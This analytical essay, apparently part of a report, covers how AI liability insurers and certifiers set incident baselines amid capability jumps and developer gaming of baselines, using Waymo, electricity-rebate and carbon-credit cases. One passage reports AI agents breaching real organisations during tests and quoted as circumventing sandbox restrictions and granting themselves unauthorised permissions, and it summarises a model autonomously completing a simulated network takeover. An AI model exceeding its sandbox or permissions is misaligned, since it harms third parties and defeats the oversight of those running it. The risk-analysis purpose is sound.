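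A certifier should also suspend the certificate after any incident large enough to count as a catastrophe under the certifier's fixed safety limit, even if the incident is too unusual to include in the routine baseline. The suspension should last until the investigation is complete.

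## What happens to a baseline when capability jumps?

A historical baseline, whether it comes from the developer's own record or from its peers, is useful only if the risk per unit of exposure stays roughly the same from one period to the next, however carefully the insurer trims the record. Statisticians call such a risk *stationary*. Car insurers can usually rely on this because, as Jang notes, the population of human drivers changes only gradually. Power companies are finding it harder to do so, since climate change is altering both the hazards that electricity grids face and how vulnerable the grids are, according to *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

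An AI developer can change its risk in a day by replacing one model with another. A *capability jump* is a change in what a system can do that is too large or too sudden for its past record to predict its risk. It can raise the expected loss by making incidents more frequent, by making each one more costly, or by adding a kind of harm that the old model couldn't cause. Take an invented developer that normally has five serious incidents a quarter, costing $20,000 each on average:

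| Effect of the new model | Ordinary incidents per quarter | Average cost | New kind of harm | Expected cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | $20,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Higher incident rate | 10 | $20,000 | None | $200,000 |
| Greater severity | 5 | $40,000 | None | $200,000 |
| New kind of harm | 5 | $20,000 | 2% chance of a $5 million loss | $200,000 |

Each change doubles the expected cost, but only the higher incident rate reliably shows up in the incident count. The new kind of harm is the hardest to notice, because about 92% of years would have no $5 million loss.

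### Evidence from 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a simulated corporate network attack called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, on this attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. According to a summary on the blog AppSec Adventures (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

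The average number of steps rose by 38%, while the number of complete takeovers went from none to three in ten. An insurer who had used Opus 4.6's results as a baseline would have expected some progress through the network but no takeovers. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the simulation had no active defenders or security monitoring, which made it easier than a real attack. The result shows that the model's abilities changed, but it doesn't show how many real companies the model could break into.

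AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulation called "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release. The rise from three completions to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because a model with a constant 45% success rate would, in 10 attempts, succeed three or fewer times about 27% of the time and six or more times about 26% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are stronger evidence.

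In summer 2026, AI models caused harm outside simulations. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after this breach. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's registration statement, as Hunton quotes it, also reports models "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a system away from anything real.

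Misconfiguring a test is a human mistake, so capability wasn't the only cause, but a weaker model would have done little damage after the same mistake. These incidents also happened during internal tests, which an insurer wouldn't normally measure, so a baseline of incidents per customer action includes neither the harm nor the exposure that produced it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and that internal use is among the least regulated.

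### Pricing self-driving cars across software releases

Jang's Waymo study examines in detail how an insurer might price a system whose software keeps changing. It uses the 648 crashes and estimated 116 million miles described earlier, and the full model is

log(crash rate) = overall level + driving conditions + city + software version + combination of city and version.

Because the terms add on a natural logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the crash rate, and a version term of 0.69 doubles it. When the software changes, the insurer can replace the version term and keep what it has learned about the city.

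The crash reports list three software versions. The main version's term is 1.81, which is the sixfold increase mentioned earlier. The other two have terms of −0.82 and −0.96, or 0.44 and 0.38 times the typical rate. Taken literally, these estimates mean the main version is about 14 to 16 times as likely to crash as the others. But its crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 24 times the typical rate.

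An insurer shouldn't use these figures, because Jang didn't have the mileage of each software version. Jang estimated total mileage from Waymo's public milestones and divided it among the cities. Suppose the two rarer versions account for 1% of crashes. If they also drove 1% of the miles, they crashed as often per mile as the main version. If they drove 10% of the miles, the main version crashed 11 times as often per mile as they did. The crash reports don't show how many miles each version drove. Jang accepts that the data are too thin to show whether a version performs differently in different cities, but treats the overall version effects as better established than they are.

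Without the missing mileage, we also can't tell whether the cities' low credibility weights (0.12 to 0.46) are too cautious, because that depends on how much the releases actually changed the risk.

Jang also tried to decide how much experience to transfer to a new city by measuring its similarity to existing ones. A machine-learning system compared 5,239 small areas using their roads, populations and past fatal crashes. It rated the similarity of Boston and San Francisco at 0.87, where 1 means identical. The idea is sensible, but Jang couldn't show that it improved predictions. In the leave-one-city-out test described earlier, the model using learned similarity scored −30.2, slightly worse than the −28.2 for a model that treated cities as unrelated.

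To find out whether there was too little data, Jang simulated a world in which the learned similarities did determine crash rates. With 648 crashes in four cities, about a quarter of the simulated tests still showed no advantage for the learned measure over ignoring similarity. About twelve cities, even with only 40 crashes each, would give an 80% chance of detecting the learned measure's advantage over a simpler similarity measure. That would be 480 crashes in total, fewer than Jang already had, so the study needed more cities to compare.

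### What carries over to language models

For an AI developer, the equivalent of adding cities is adding model versions. Suppose the variance of true incident rates between developers is *D*, and the variance between versions of one developer's model is *V*. If versions vary independently around the developer's usual level, the weight on its average record over *n* past versions can't exceed

*D* / (*D* + *V*/*n*),

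even if the insurer knows each past version's rate exactly. If *D* and *V* are equal, the limit is 0.5 after one version and 0.8 after four. A billion more conversations with the same model wouldn't raise the 0.5. The credibility formula in its usual form has no such limit, so a developer with very heavy usage could earn a weight close to 1 from a model it is about to retire.

Insurers can also use Jang's method of updating for a new AI model, starting with a wide range of possible incident rates so that early experience moves the estimate quickly. For example, Jang's forecast for a launch in Miami has a median of 0.68 crashes per million miles and a range from 0.05 to 11.3. Three crashes in the first million miles would roughly triple the median, to 2.13. The forecast for Denver is less uncertain, so the same three crashes would raise its median only from 0.98 to 1.76.

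A language model developer can log usage by model, which is an advantage over Waymo's public data. Trout and colleagues include the model version among the data that providers could share with insurers. But new driving software still drives a car, so insurers can count the same kinds of crash before and after an update, while a new language model may lead customers to hand over jobs they never gave its predecessor. A version term can multiply the rate of familiar incidents, but it can't predict a type of incident that isn't in the data.

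### How quickly would an insurer notice?

Suppose the insurer of the invented developer keeps its old baseline of five incidents a quarter and investigates if there are ten or more. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution and exposure stays constant, the chances of an alarm are:

| True average after the release | Alarm in the first quarter | Alarm within two quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (no change) | 3% | 6% |
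| 7.5 | 22% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 79% |
| 15 | 93% | Over 99% |

A doubling of the incident rate therefore has only a slightly better than even chance of triggering the alarm in the first quarter. It goes unnoticed for two quarters about 21% of the time, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Late reporting would delay detection further.

Lowering the alarm threshold to eight incidents raises the chance of detecting a doubled incident rate within one quarter from 54% to 78%, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm from 3% to 13%. A good compromise is to use the lower threshold only in the first quarters after a release, when the insurer has particular reason to suspect a change. This works if an alarm leads only to an inspection. Raising premiums automatically would be unfair, because chance alone would trigger the alarm in 13% of quarters when the incident rate hadn't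 changed.

More data helps with common incidents. If 50 incidents a quarter is normal, an alarm set at 64 has about the same 3% false-alarm rate and would almost certainly catch a doubling of the rate. More data helps much less with rare disasters. If an event normally happens once in 20 years and the new model makes it happen once in 10, the chance of seeing even one in the first quarter is only 2.5%.

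An increase in severity is also hard to see. Claim costs vary widely, with a standard deviation that may well be twice the average. At five incidents a quarter, the total cost would then have a standard deviation equal to its mean. If the average claim doubled, the expected total would rise by only one standard deviation, which is well within ordinary fluctuation. Waiting for a jump to show up in the record is therefore a poor strategy, except for large increases in common incidents.

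### Resetting the record at each release

An insurer could start a new baseline with each model version. The old model's incidents then can't distort the new model's figure, but the new model has no record. With the credibility settings used for Developer A, if a model has ordinary usage, its own record would get a weight of 0.11 after one quarter and 0.27 after three. If the developer then retires it, nearly three-quarters of its baseline will still have come from other models.

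The insurer also has to decide what counts as a new version. A rule that is too strict would reset the record after every minor correction, while a rule based on names would have missed the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. A workable contract might require a reset whenever the developer changes the model's parameters, tools or permissions enough to alter its results on an agreed set of tests.

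A less drastic method is to keep the old record after a release but count only part of its exposure. If Developer A has 80 units of past exposure and the insurer counts only 20 of them, its credibility weight falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Developer A averages 8 incidents a quarter and its peers average 10, so its baseline rises from 9 to 9.6.

The adjustment moves the baseline in the wrong direction for a developer with a bad record. If Developer A's own average were 20, the release would lower its baseline from 15 to 12. The insurer would cut its expected losses by 20% just as it became less certain about them. Reducing the credibility weight accounts for the old record being less relevant, but doesn't show whether the new model is safer or more dangerous. The insurer needs test results to judge that, and should add a separate charge for the uncertainty.

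### Contracts that change with the model

A *reopener* is a clause that lets a premium, baseline or certificate change before its term ends when a stated event occurs. A test result is a good trigger because it can come before any incident. Trout and colleagues describe retesting policyholders every quarter and giving them time to fix any problems before a second round of tests. Policyholders that don't fix the problems face a new premium or non-renewal.

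A reopener clause can fail because the test is noisy. Suppose a contract reopens when a model completes an attack simulation in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 30% would fail to trigger the clause about 38% of the time, while one with a true rate of only 15% would trigger it about 18% of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 23 successes, these error rates fall to about 5% and 2%. The clause can also fail to trigger if the test doesn't cover the new ability.

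The contract should also state what happens when the clause applies. If the insurer can set any price, the developer may lose its cover just when its risk rises. A schedule of premiums for different results gives both sides more certainty. The clause must also suspend any adjustment limit, or that limit could leave dozens of incidents unpriced.

Some policies already apply a stricter rule: they cover only a named model, so the insurer's responsibility ends when that model is replaced. Hunton advises buyers to check whether a policy covers the more capable systems they may deploy during its term. The restriction protects the insurer from a jump in capability that the premium didn't account for, but it can leave victims with nobody able to pay them. It would also exclude harm caused by an unreleased model during internal testing, unless the policy named that model. The restriction makes much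 more sense for a certificate. If approval ends when the model changes, the developer has to show that the replacement is safe before using it, which better protects the public.

A *usage-based premium* rises automatically with metered activity. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If usage grew as fast, a premium based on the previous year's usage would cover only about a quarter of the actual exposure. Metering accounts for that growth, but not for a new model that causes twice as much harm per action. An insurer could partly correct for this by setting a different price per action for each model, but it would still need tests or loss data to set those prices.

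American medical device law allows another approach, which is to approve changes in advance. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. Under FDA guidance, the plan for an AI device should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and how it will manage their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The law also guards against drift by requiring any company that later uses the device as a predicate to compare its new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not one modified under the plan.

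A certifier could similarly allow updates to an AI model without a full review as long as its results stay within agreed limits of those of the version originally certified. Anything outside the limits would need a full review. This approach suits a medical device better than a general-purpose model because the device has a defined use. A developer can plan to improve tumour detection in scans, but it can't describe in advance an ability it discovers only after training. The approach also fails if a dangerous change doesn't affect results on the agreed tests.

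### A threshold on the rate of progress

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a measure of how fast each developer's models are improving. It would take effect once progress had been at least five times as fast as the historical trend for at least three months. They designed it to detect AI systems speeding up AI research, but an insurer could also use it to decide when to stop relying on past records.

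The figure combines existing company thresholds. OpenAI's threshold refers to a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to double the normal rate, which the paper interprets as lasting a year. If the trend is *r* points a year, five times the trend for three months produces (5*r* − *r*) × 3/12 = *r* points of progress above the trend, and twice the trend for a year produces the same amount, (2*r* − *r*) × 1 = *r*.

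To measure progress, the paper uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. If *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date, the rate of improvement since an earlier model is

(*C*ₙ − *C*ₖ) / (*t*ₙ − *t*ₖ).

Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the trend of 16.4 calculated from two earlier Claude models, well below the threshold of 5 times. The ratio is 3.3 when measured from Opus 4.6, which was released only 61 days before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold over the 134 days.

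The trend has to come from a fixed period. If progress speeds up by 50% every year, after four years it will be about five times as fast as at the start but never more than 1.5 times as fast as the year before, so an insurer who kept updating the trend would never see a break from it.

A model that completed a network attack no earlier model had managed therefore fell far short of the threshold. This is a serious weakness for pricing harm, because a general index can rise moderately while one dangerous ability becomes usable. The measure is also retrospective, since a model has to exist before anyone can score it. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold, and that the index depends on its mix of benchmarks. If a model crossed the threshold, that would still be a good reason to stop relying on old records, but an insurer couldn't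 assume the records remained valid just because no model had crossed it.

### Buffers that grow when progress speeds up

An insurer can also prepare for capability jumps by holding more in reserve when jumps seem more likely. Mehta borrows this idea from Basel III, the international banking rules written after the 2008 financial crisis. They let regulators make banks hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast, and allow them to hold less later. In Mehta's version, a rapid rise in AI capability across the industry would lead to stricter requirements, such as more testing, extra independent audits and slower deployment.

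The trigger would be a "Capability Surge Index", based on recent growth in a measure of how much damage the leading developers' models could do. For each model, the measure is

effective training compute × autonomy × reach.

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. If every developer's agents became twice as autonomous, the scores wouldn't change, so the measure would miss an important kind of jump. Mehta partly addresses this by adding faster signals, including progress on agent benchmarks and results that cross an agreed danger threshold. Such a result could tighten the requirements immediately.

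For an insurer, the buffer would be an extra margin in the premium, backed by more capital. If the margin is normally 20% of expected losses and rises in proportion to the speed of progress, it would be 53% when progress is 2.7 times the trend. That would cover an increase from five incidents a quarter to about 7.7, but not a doubling to ten. The calculation assumes that faster general progress means proportionately more risk, which nobody has shown.

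In a calm period, an insurer can reasonably reduce its margin once its baseline has caught up with the new risk, because the margin was there to cover the delay. A certifier should relax only the extra precautions it added for rapid change. It should keep those that the model's existing abilities require, because a calm period doesn't make a dangerous model safe.

Mehta's proposal is untested and meant to start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta concedes that developers might race to pass a milestone before stricter rules begin, and that AI capability is much harder to audit than a bank's capital. Central banks can also lend to a failing financial system, but nobody has an equivalent way to reverse the spread of a dangerous AI system. These differences make the banking precedent weak evidence that the buffers would work.

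### Sudden jumps or a fast trend?

Before Mythos Preview, AISI had been tracking the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to the news site CyberScoop, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in early 2026 about every five. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. CyberScoop reports that it is unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

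Two developers reached a similar level in the same month, which suggests a trend. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the results as part of a broader pattern, in which cyberattack ability emerges from general improvements in autonomy and programming. But no earlier model had completed the attack, which is evidence for a jump instead.

Both descriptions can be right, because steady improvement in the parts of a task can produce a sudden change in the whole. If each of the 32 steps succeeded independently with probability *p*, a model would complete the attack with probability *p*³². Raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would then raise the chance of completing the attack from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but Anterola and colleagues also multiply the probabilities of successive stages when they model cyberattacks.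 An insurer who tracked only the average success rate per step could see slow, regular progress while the chance of a complete attack doubled.

If risk follows a steady trend, the insurer can build expected growth into the premium. Suppose expected losses grow in proportion to the length of task a model can complete. If that length doubles every eight months, expected losses over a one-year policy would average 1.76 times their starting level. If it doubles every five months, they would average 2.57 times. An insurer who charged for the eight-month trend would collect about a third too little if the five-month trend were correct, so even a baseline that includes a trend needs frequent updates.

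If risk jumps at particular releases, a smooth adjustment will be too high before the jump and too low afterwards. The insurer then needs terms that respond to the release itself or to its test results:

| Remedy | What sets it off | If risk jumps at one release | If risk rises a little at every release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for each version | A new version | Drops the misleading record, but has little to replace it | Throws away records that are still nearly right |
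| Lower credibility weight | Any release | Moves towards peers, which may not have changed | Works fairly well if peers improve at a similar pace |
| Reopener | A test result | Responds quickly if the test covers the new ability | Misses small steps if compared only with the last model |
| Cover for a named model | Replacement of the model | Protects the insurer and may leave victims unpaid | Requires constant renegotiation |
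| Usage-based premium | Metered activity | Misses greater harm per action | Keeps up only with growth in use |
| Change plan | A change within agreed limits | Sends a measurable jump to full review | Works if the original version remains the reference |
| Threshold on progress | Progress far above the trend | May respond, but only after the model exists | Stays silent unless growth becomes extreme |
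| Larger buffer | Faster progress across the industry | Helps only if it was large enough beforehand | Has time to grow |

An insurer that can't tell which pattern it faces can include expected growth in the premium and add a reopener that compares each new model with the one in use when the policy began. If each of four releases in a year raised expected losses by 20%, expected losses would more than double, but a reopener that required a 50% increase over the previous model would never take effect. If the reopener measured the increase from the start of the policy, it would take effect at the third release.

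## Why might a developer want its own baseline to look bad?

If a reopener clause compares each new model with the one in use when the policy began, the developer benefits from having that first model look riskier than it is. Suppose the clause takes effect when expected losses rise by 50%. If the insurer correctly estimates the first model's expected losses at $100,000, the terms change when expected losses reach $150,000. If it estimates them at $130,000, the terms don't change until expected losses reach $195,000, nearly double their true starting level.

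A developer can get a lenient baseline in two ways. In the *ratchet effect*, it holds back improvements because performing well now would make its future baseline stricter. In *baseline inflation*, it makes the reference period (the period from which the insurer or certifier calculates the baseline) look worse, so that later performance looks like an improvement. The ratchet effect can occur without the developer saying anything false, as when it puts off an expensive safeguard because it would gain little from adding it.

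### When does a strict baseline hurt the developer?

A developer benefits from a bad-looking baseline only if it earns something by beating the baseline, such as a discount, a bonus or a certificate. Under ordinary experience rating, a bad record raises the premium, so the developer wants its record to look good. The buyer of an Armilla policy also wants a good first test, because the policy pays out when the chatbot later performs worse than it did on that test.

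A contract can include both incentives. Suppose an insurer charges *c* for each incident it expects next year and also pays the developer *b* for each incident below the baseline (and charges *b* for each one above it). If avoiding one incident lowers next year's baseline by *Z*, the developer gains *b* now, then loses *bZ* of next year's reward but saves *cZ* on next year's premium. If a dollar next year is worth *δ* today, avoiding the incident is worth

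*b* − *δZ*(*b* − *c*).

With *c* = $20,000, *b* = $10,000, *Z* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.95, that comes to $14,750, more than the bonus alone. When the bonus is smaller than the charge per expected incident, the developer has no reason to hold back. A certifier charges no premium for expected incidents, so *c* is zero and the ratchet has its full effect.

### How much of the reward is left?

With *c* = 0, the formula becomes

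incentive left = *b*(1 − *δZ*).

If the next baseline depends entirely on this year's record (*Z* = 1) and *δ* is 0.95, the developer keeps only 5% of the reward. If the developer's own record and an outside figure each get half the weight, the developer keeps about 52%. The same percentages apply to a lasting improvement. A safeguard that prevents one incident every year would earn *b* every year against a fixed baseline. When *Z* = 1, it earns *b* only once, because after that the developer is just meeting its target.

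Using a longer record doesn't help much. With a four-year rolling mean, each avoided incident lowers the next four baselines by a quarter each, which leaves

1 − (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴)/4 = 12%.

The baseline tightens more slowly but by the same total amount, so the developer gains only because some of the loss comes later.

| Baseline rule | Share of the reward left |
|---|---|
| Last year's record | 5% |
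| Rolling mean of four years | 12% |
| Exponentially weighted mean (*α* = 0.25) | 17% |
| Last year's record, with half the weight on an outside figure | 52% |
| Four-year mean, with half the weight on an outside figure | 56% |
| Last year's record, with 80% of the weight on an outside figure | 81% |

If the baseline is a rolling mean of the developer's own record, it would have to cover about 30 years for the developer to keep half the reward for improving. This is a problem for credibility theory, which gives a developer's record more weight as the developer's exposure grows. The added weight makes the baseline more accurate but leaves the largest developers with the least reason to improve.

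### What economists have found about the ratchet

Economists first studied the problem in planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its target got a higher one the next year. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called basing future targets on current performance an almost universal feature of economic planning. He modelled a manager who weighs a higher reward now against higher targets later.

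Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, modeled a planner that hasn't promised how it will set later targets and can't tell whether a firm is highly productive. The planner offers a payment scheme, observes the firm's output, and then offers a new scheme. A productive firm that does its best reveals what it can do, and the planner then offers terms that leave the firm with no surplus. The firm may therefore imitate a less productive one.

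The planner can prevent this by paying more per unit in the first period, so that imitation costs the firm too much. In the paper's worked example, the cost of production rises with the square of output. A productive firm always reveals itself if the first-period payment per unit is at least

√(*δ* × *H* / (*H* − *L*))

times what a unit is worth to the planner, where *H* and *L* are the productivities of the two types of firm. With *δ* = 0.95, the planner must pay 1.4 times the unit's value if the better firm is twice as productive, and 2.4 times if it is only 20% more productive. Similar firms are harder to tell apart because imitating a slightly weaker firm costs so little.

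For a certifier, output corresponds to incidents avoided. If two developers differ only slightly in how cheaply they can improve, getting the better one to show what it can do could be very expensive. Freixas and his co-authors found that a planner sometimes does better by offering terms that only the more productive firm will accept, even if the planner would want both firms to operate if there were only one period. A certifier could similarly offer a demanding certificate that only the most capable developers would seek, although the others would then operate without one.

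The problem may be worse when the technology is new. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* discusses firms that install new equipment and must learn, along with their workers, what standard is reasonable. Adjusting the standard as they learn is efficient, but it weakens the workers' incentive in the meantime. AI developers could face the same problem repeatedly, since each new model is like new equipment.

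Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, observed substantial ratchet effects in an experimental labour market without competition. The effects nearly disappeared when competition was introduced, whether market conditions favoured the firms or the workers. Similarly, a developer can better resist a tougher target if it can take its good record to a rival insurer, but it lacks that protection if it needs one particular regulator's approval.

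Evidence from real companies needs more caution, because *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) shows that the tests in earlier research can detect a ratchet effect where none exists. The theory gives good reason to expect the effect, but the percentages in the table measure the strength of the incentive, not how much developers would hold back.

### Electricity rebates and invented savings

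The evidence for inflated baselines is more direct, and much of it comes from programs that pay people to use less electricity when power is scarce. The operator can't observe how much a customer would otherwise have used, so it estimates this from past consumption. Customers can therefore earn more later by using more while the operator is measuring.

The economist Frank Wolak's Anaheim study, *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing*, followed 123 California households from June to October 2005. On critical days, one group could earn rebates for using less electricity than a reference level during peak hours, and a control group could not. The rebate group used an average of 12% less than the control group in those hours. But the utility paid rebates for almost seven times the reduction that this comparison implied, so most of the rebates were for savings that had not happened.

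Much of the 12% also came from a higher starting point, because the rebate households used more electricity than the control group on ordinary days. This is consistent with some households deliberately raising their reference levels, but doesn't prove it. Wolak concludes, more cautiously, that the method for setting the reference level was too generous.

An insurer can pay for improvements that never happened even if nobody manipulates the baseline. Suppose a developer's true average is 8 incidents a quarter and its baseline is correctly set at 8. If the developer earns a reward for every incident below 8 and pays nothing for those above, it will earn rewards for an average of 1.1 "avoided" incidents a quarter by chance alone. The insurer should therefore charge for bad quarters at the same rate as it rewards good ones, or start rewards only at some margin below the baseline.

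Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, seems to have acted much more deliberately. The federal energy regulator set out its findings in FERC's *Petition for an Order Affirming the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's August 29, 2013 Order* (2013). The mill normally used about 20 megawatts, generating 4 itself and buying 16 from the grid. In July 2007 it joined a New England program that set each participant's baseline from its average grid use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. on five business days. On each of those days, Lincoln cut its own generation by 3 megawatts during exactly those hours and bought about 19 megawatts from the grid. When it returned to normal operation afterwards, it appeared to save 3 megawatts.

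The program updated the baseline continuously, which should have corrected it. But the operator left out every day on which it had accepted an offer to cut consumption, since those days weren't typical. If it accepted a company's offers every day, that company could keep its first baseline indefinitely. The rule was sensible for honest participants, and an AI insurer might well adopt something similar, such as leaving out the weeks in which a developer runs a special safety program. An insurer that does this should limit how long a baseline can go without fresh data.

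Inflating the baseline was cheap. Over the five days, Lincoln bought about 3 × 11 × 5 = 165 extra megawatt-hours, which would have cost $16,500 even at $100 each. FERC put the unjust profits at $379,016. FERC ordered Lincoln to repay them and added a $5 million penalty, which Lincoln had not paid when FERC asked a federal court to enforce the order.

Another Maine mill, Rumford Paper, had adopted a similar scheme on the advice of an energy consultant, Richard Silkman. FERC fined Silkman $1.25 million and his firm $7.5 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). Rumford settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England*. It agreed to give up $2.8 million in profits and pay a $10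 million penalty. But because Rumford was bankrupt, FERC's enforcement staff accepted $3,036,419 in total, only $200,000 more than the profits, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (2013).

### Factories that made more waste gas

Factories that produce the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a carbon market created by the Kyoto Protocol, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) explains that each tonne destroyed earned 11,700 credits. At most factories, the annual limit on credits depended on the highest annual HCFC-22 production in a reference period ending in 2004, multiplied by the lowest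 ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 (or 3%, if lower).

The regulators had announced the program in 2003, so factory managers had at least a year to raise their limits. A factory with a 3% waste ratio that produced an extra 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant in its best year would have raised its limit by 30 tonnes of HFC-23, or 351,000 credits, in every year of a crediting period of at least seven years. Munnings and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Michael Wara as evidence that factories increased their emissions during the reference period. A factory could inflate its highest production figure in a single year, but to raise its lowest waste ratio it would have needed a higher ratio in every year, including those before the announcement.

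Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found a different kind of manipulation that took place after crediting began. Factories generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for destroying it. How much refrigerant they produced also seemed to depend mainly on the program's rules. This suggests that factories made some of the HFC-23 to earn credits for destroying it. An AI insurer would create the same incentive if it rewarded a developer for each attack that its safeguards blocked, because the developer could arrange for more attacks. The insurer should instead base any reward on the harm that gets through.

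*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects in Russia* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined three projects in a related scheme. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 the projects removed safeguards from their official documents and raised gas production to unprecedented levels. The timing is strong evidence because the same plants behaved differently once the safeguards were gone. But Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*.

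Munnings and colleagues object that critics have counted only the excess credits. The reference rules were also conservative in some respects, and they held each factory's limit constant while refrigerant production was growing, so some real reductions earned no credits. In their middle scenario, factories received credits for 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 that they hadn't prevented and none for 5,941 tonnes that they had. These amounts nearly cancel out, but the result depends heavily on how fast emissions would have grown without the program. The net effect ranged from 7,977 tonnes of extra emissions in the low-growth scenario to a reduction of 34,000 tonnes in the high-growth scenario.

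Inflation can still be harmful even if the middle scenario is right. A regulator that makes every baseline stricter to offset inflation may get the total right, but it rewards honest participants too little and those that inflated the most too much.

### Would an AI developer do the same?

The mill and the refrigerant factories could raise the measured quantity at little cost to themselves. A developer that deliberately caused serious incidents would hurt its users, face lawsuits and lose customers. Its potential gain from each extra incident in the reference period is

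*b* × (*Z* / *n*) × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*^*T*),

where *n* is the number of years in the reference period and *T* the number of years for which the baseline then stays fixed. With a one-year reference period, a five-year term and *Z* = 1, the gain is 4.3*b*, or $43,000 if the reward is $10,000 per incident. Few developers would risk a scandal for that.

Delaying a safeguard is much easier. Suppose a developer averages 8 incidents a quarter, and three months before its reference year ends it finishes a safeguard that would cut the average to 5. If it installs the safeguard immediately, it expects 29 incidents that year and gets a baseline of 7.25 a quarter. If it waits three months, it expects 32 and gets a baseline of 8. When it later has 5 incidents a quarter, it is credited with an improvement of 3 instead of 2.25, which raises its reward by a third. At $10,000 per incident, the delay is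 worth about $129,000 over five years. The delay also leads to three additional serious incidents on average, and an outsider would struggle to tell it apart from ordinary caution about releasing untested software.

A developer can inflate its baseline even more easily by reporting incidents more fully. If it normally records half its incidents but searches its logs thoroughly during the reference year, its incident rate will seem to halve when it returns to its usual practice. It doesn't have to invent any incidents to do this. The developer could also have evaluators run the first safety test before it has switched on all of its safeguards, then switch on the rest for later tests.

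How strongly other motives would restrain a developer from inflating its baseline depends partly on who bears the losses from the harm. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses. The supplier may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment. In the main version of the model, the supplier bears no liability or reputational loss. That assumption is too pessimistic for a well-known developer after a public disaster, but more realistic for everyday errors in another company's product, which the paper focuses on. Everyday errors are also common enough to make up most of an incident count, so the developer's other motives may be weakest where a baseline is easiest to inflate.

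The electricity and carbon cases are therefore good evidence that companies will exploit a baseline when they have little to lose by it. They are of little use in judging whether an AI developer would allow a grave incident to earn a bonus, and they provide no estimate of how many developers would delay a safeguard.

### Remedies

Munnings and colleagues suggest not announcing a program while participants can still manipulate the reference period. An insurer can do this by using logs from before negotiations began. A public certifier usually can't surprise developers, because legislation takes time. For example, Illinois's audit duties begin in 2028, so a certifier that used that year as its reference period would have given developers more than a year's notice.

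A past reference period also works only once, since developers will expect the next one. It also conflicts with the need to update baselines quickly, because a period early enough to be safe from manipulation may describe a model that is no longer in use. Testing a preserved copy of the old model alongside the new one partly solves this. If the copy includes the old safeguards, the developer can't distort the comparison by keeping selective records, but it can still delay a safeguard to make its baseline look worse.

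Choosing the reference quarter at random doesn't improve on averaging. If an insurer randomly picks one of eight quarters afterwards, an extra incident in any quarter has a one-in-eight chance of counting in full. The developer's expected gain from that incident is the same as if the insurer averaged all eight quarters, and the baseline is less reliable.

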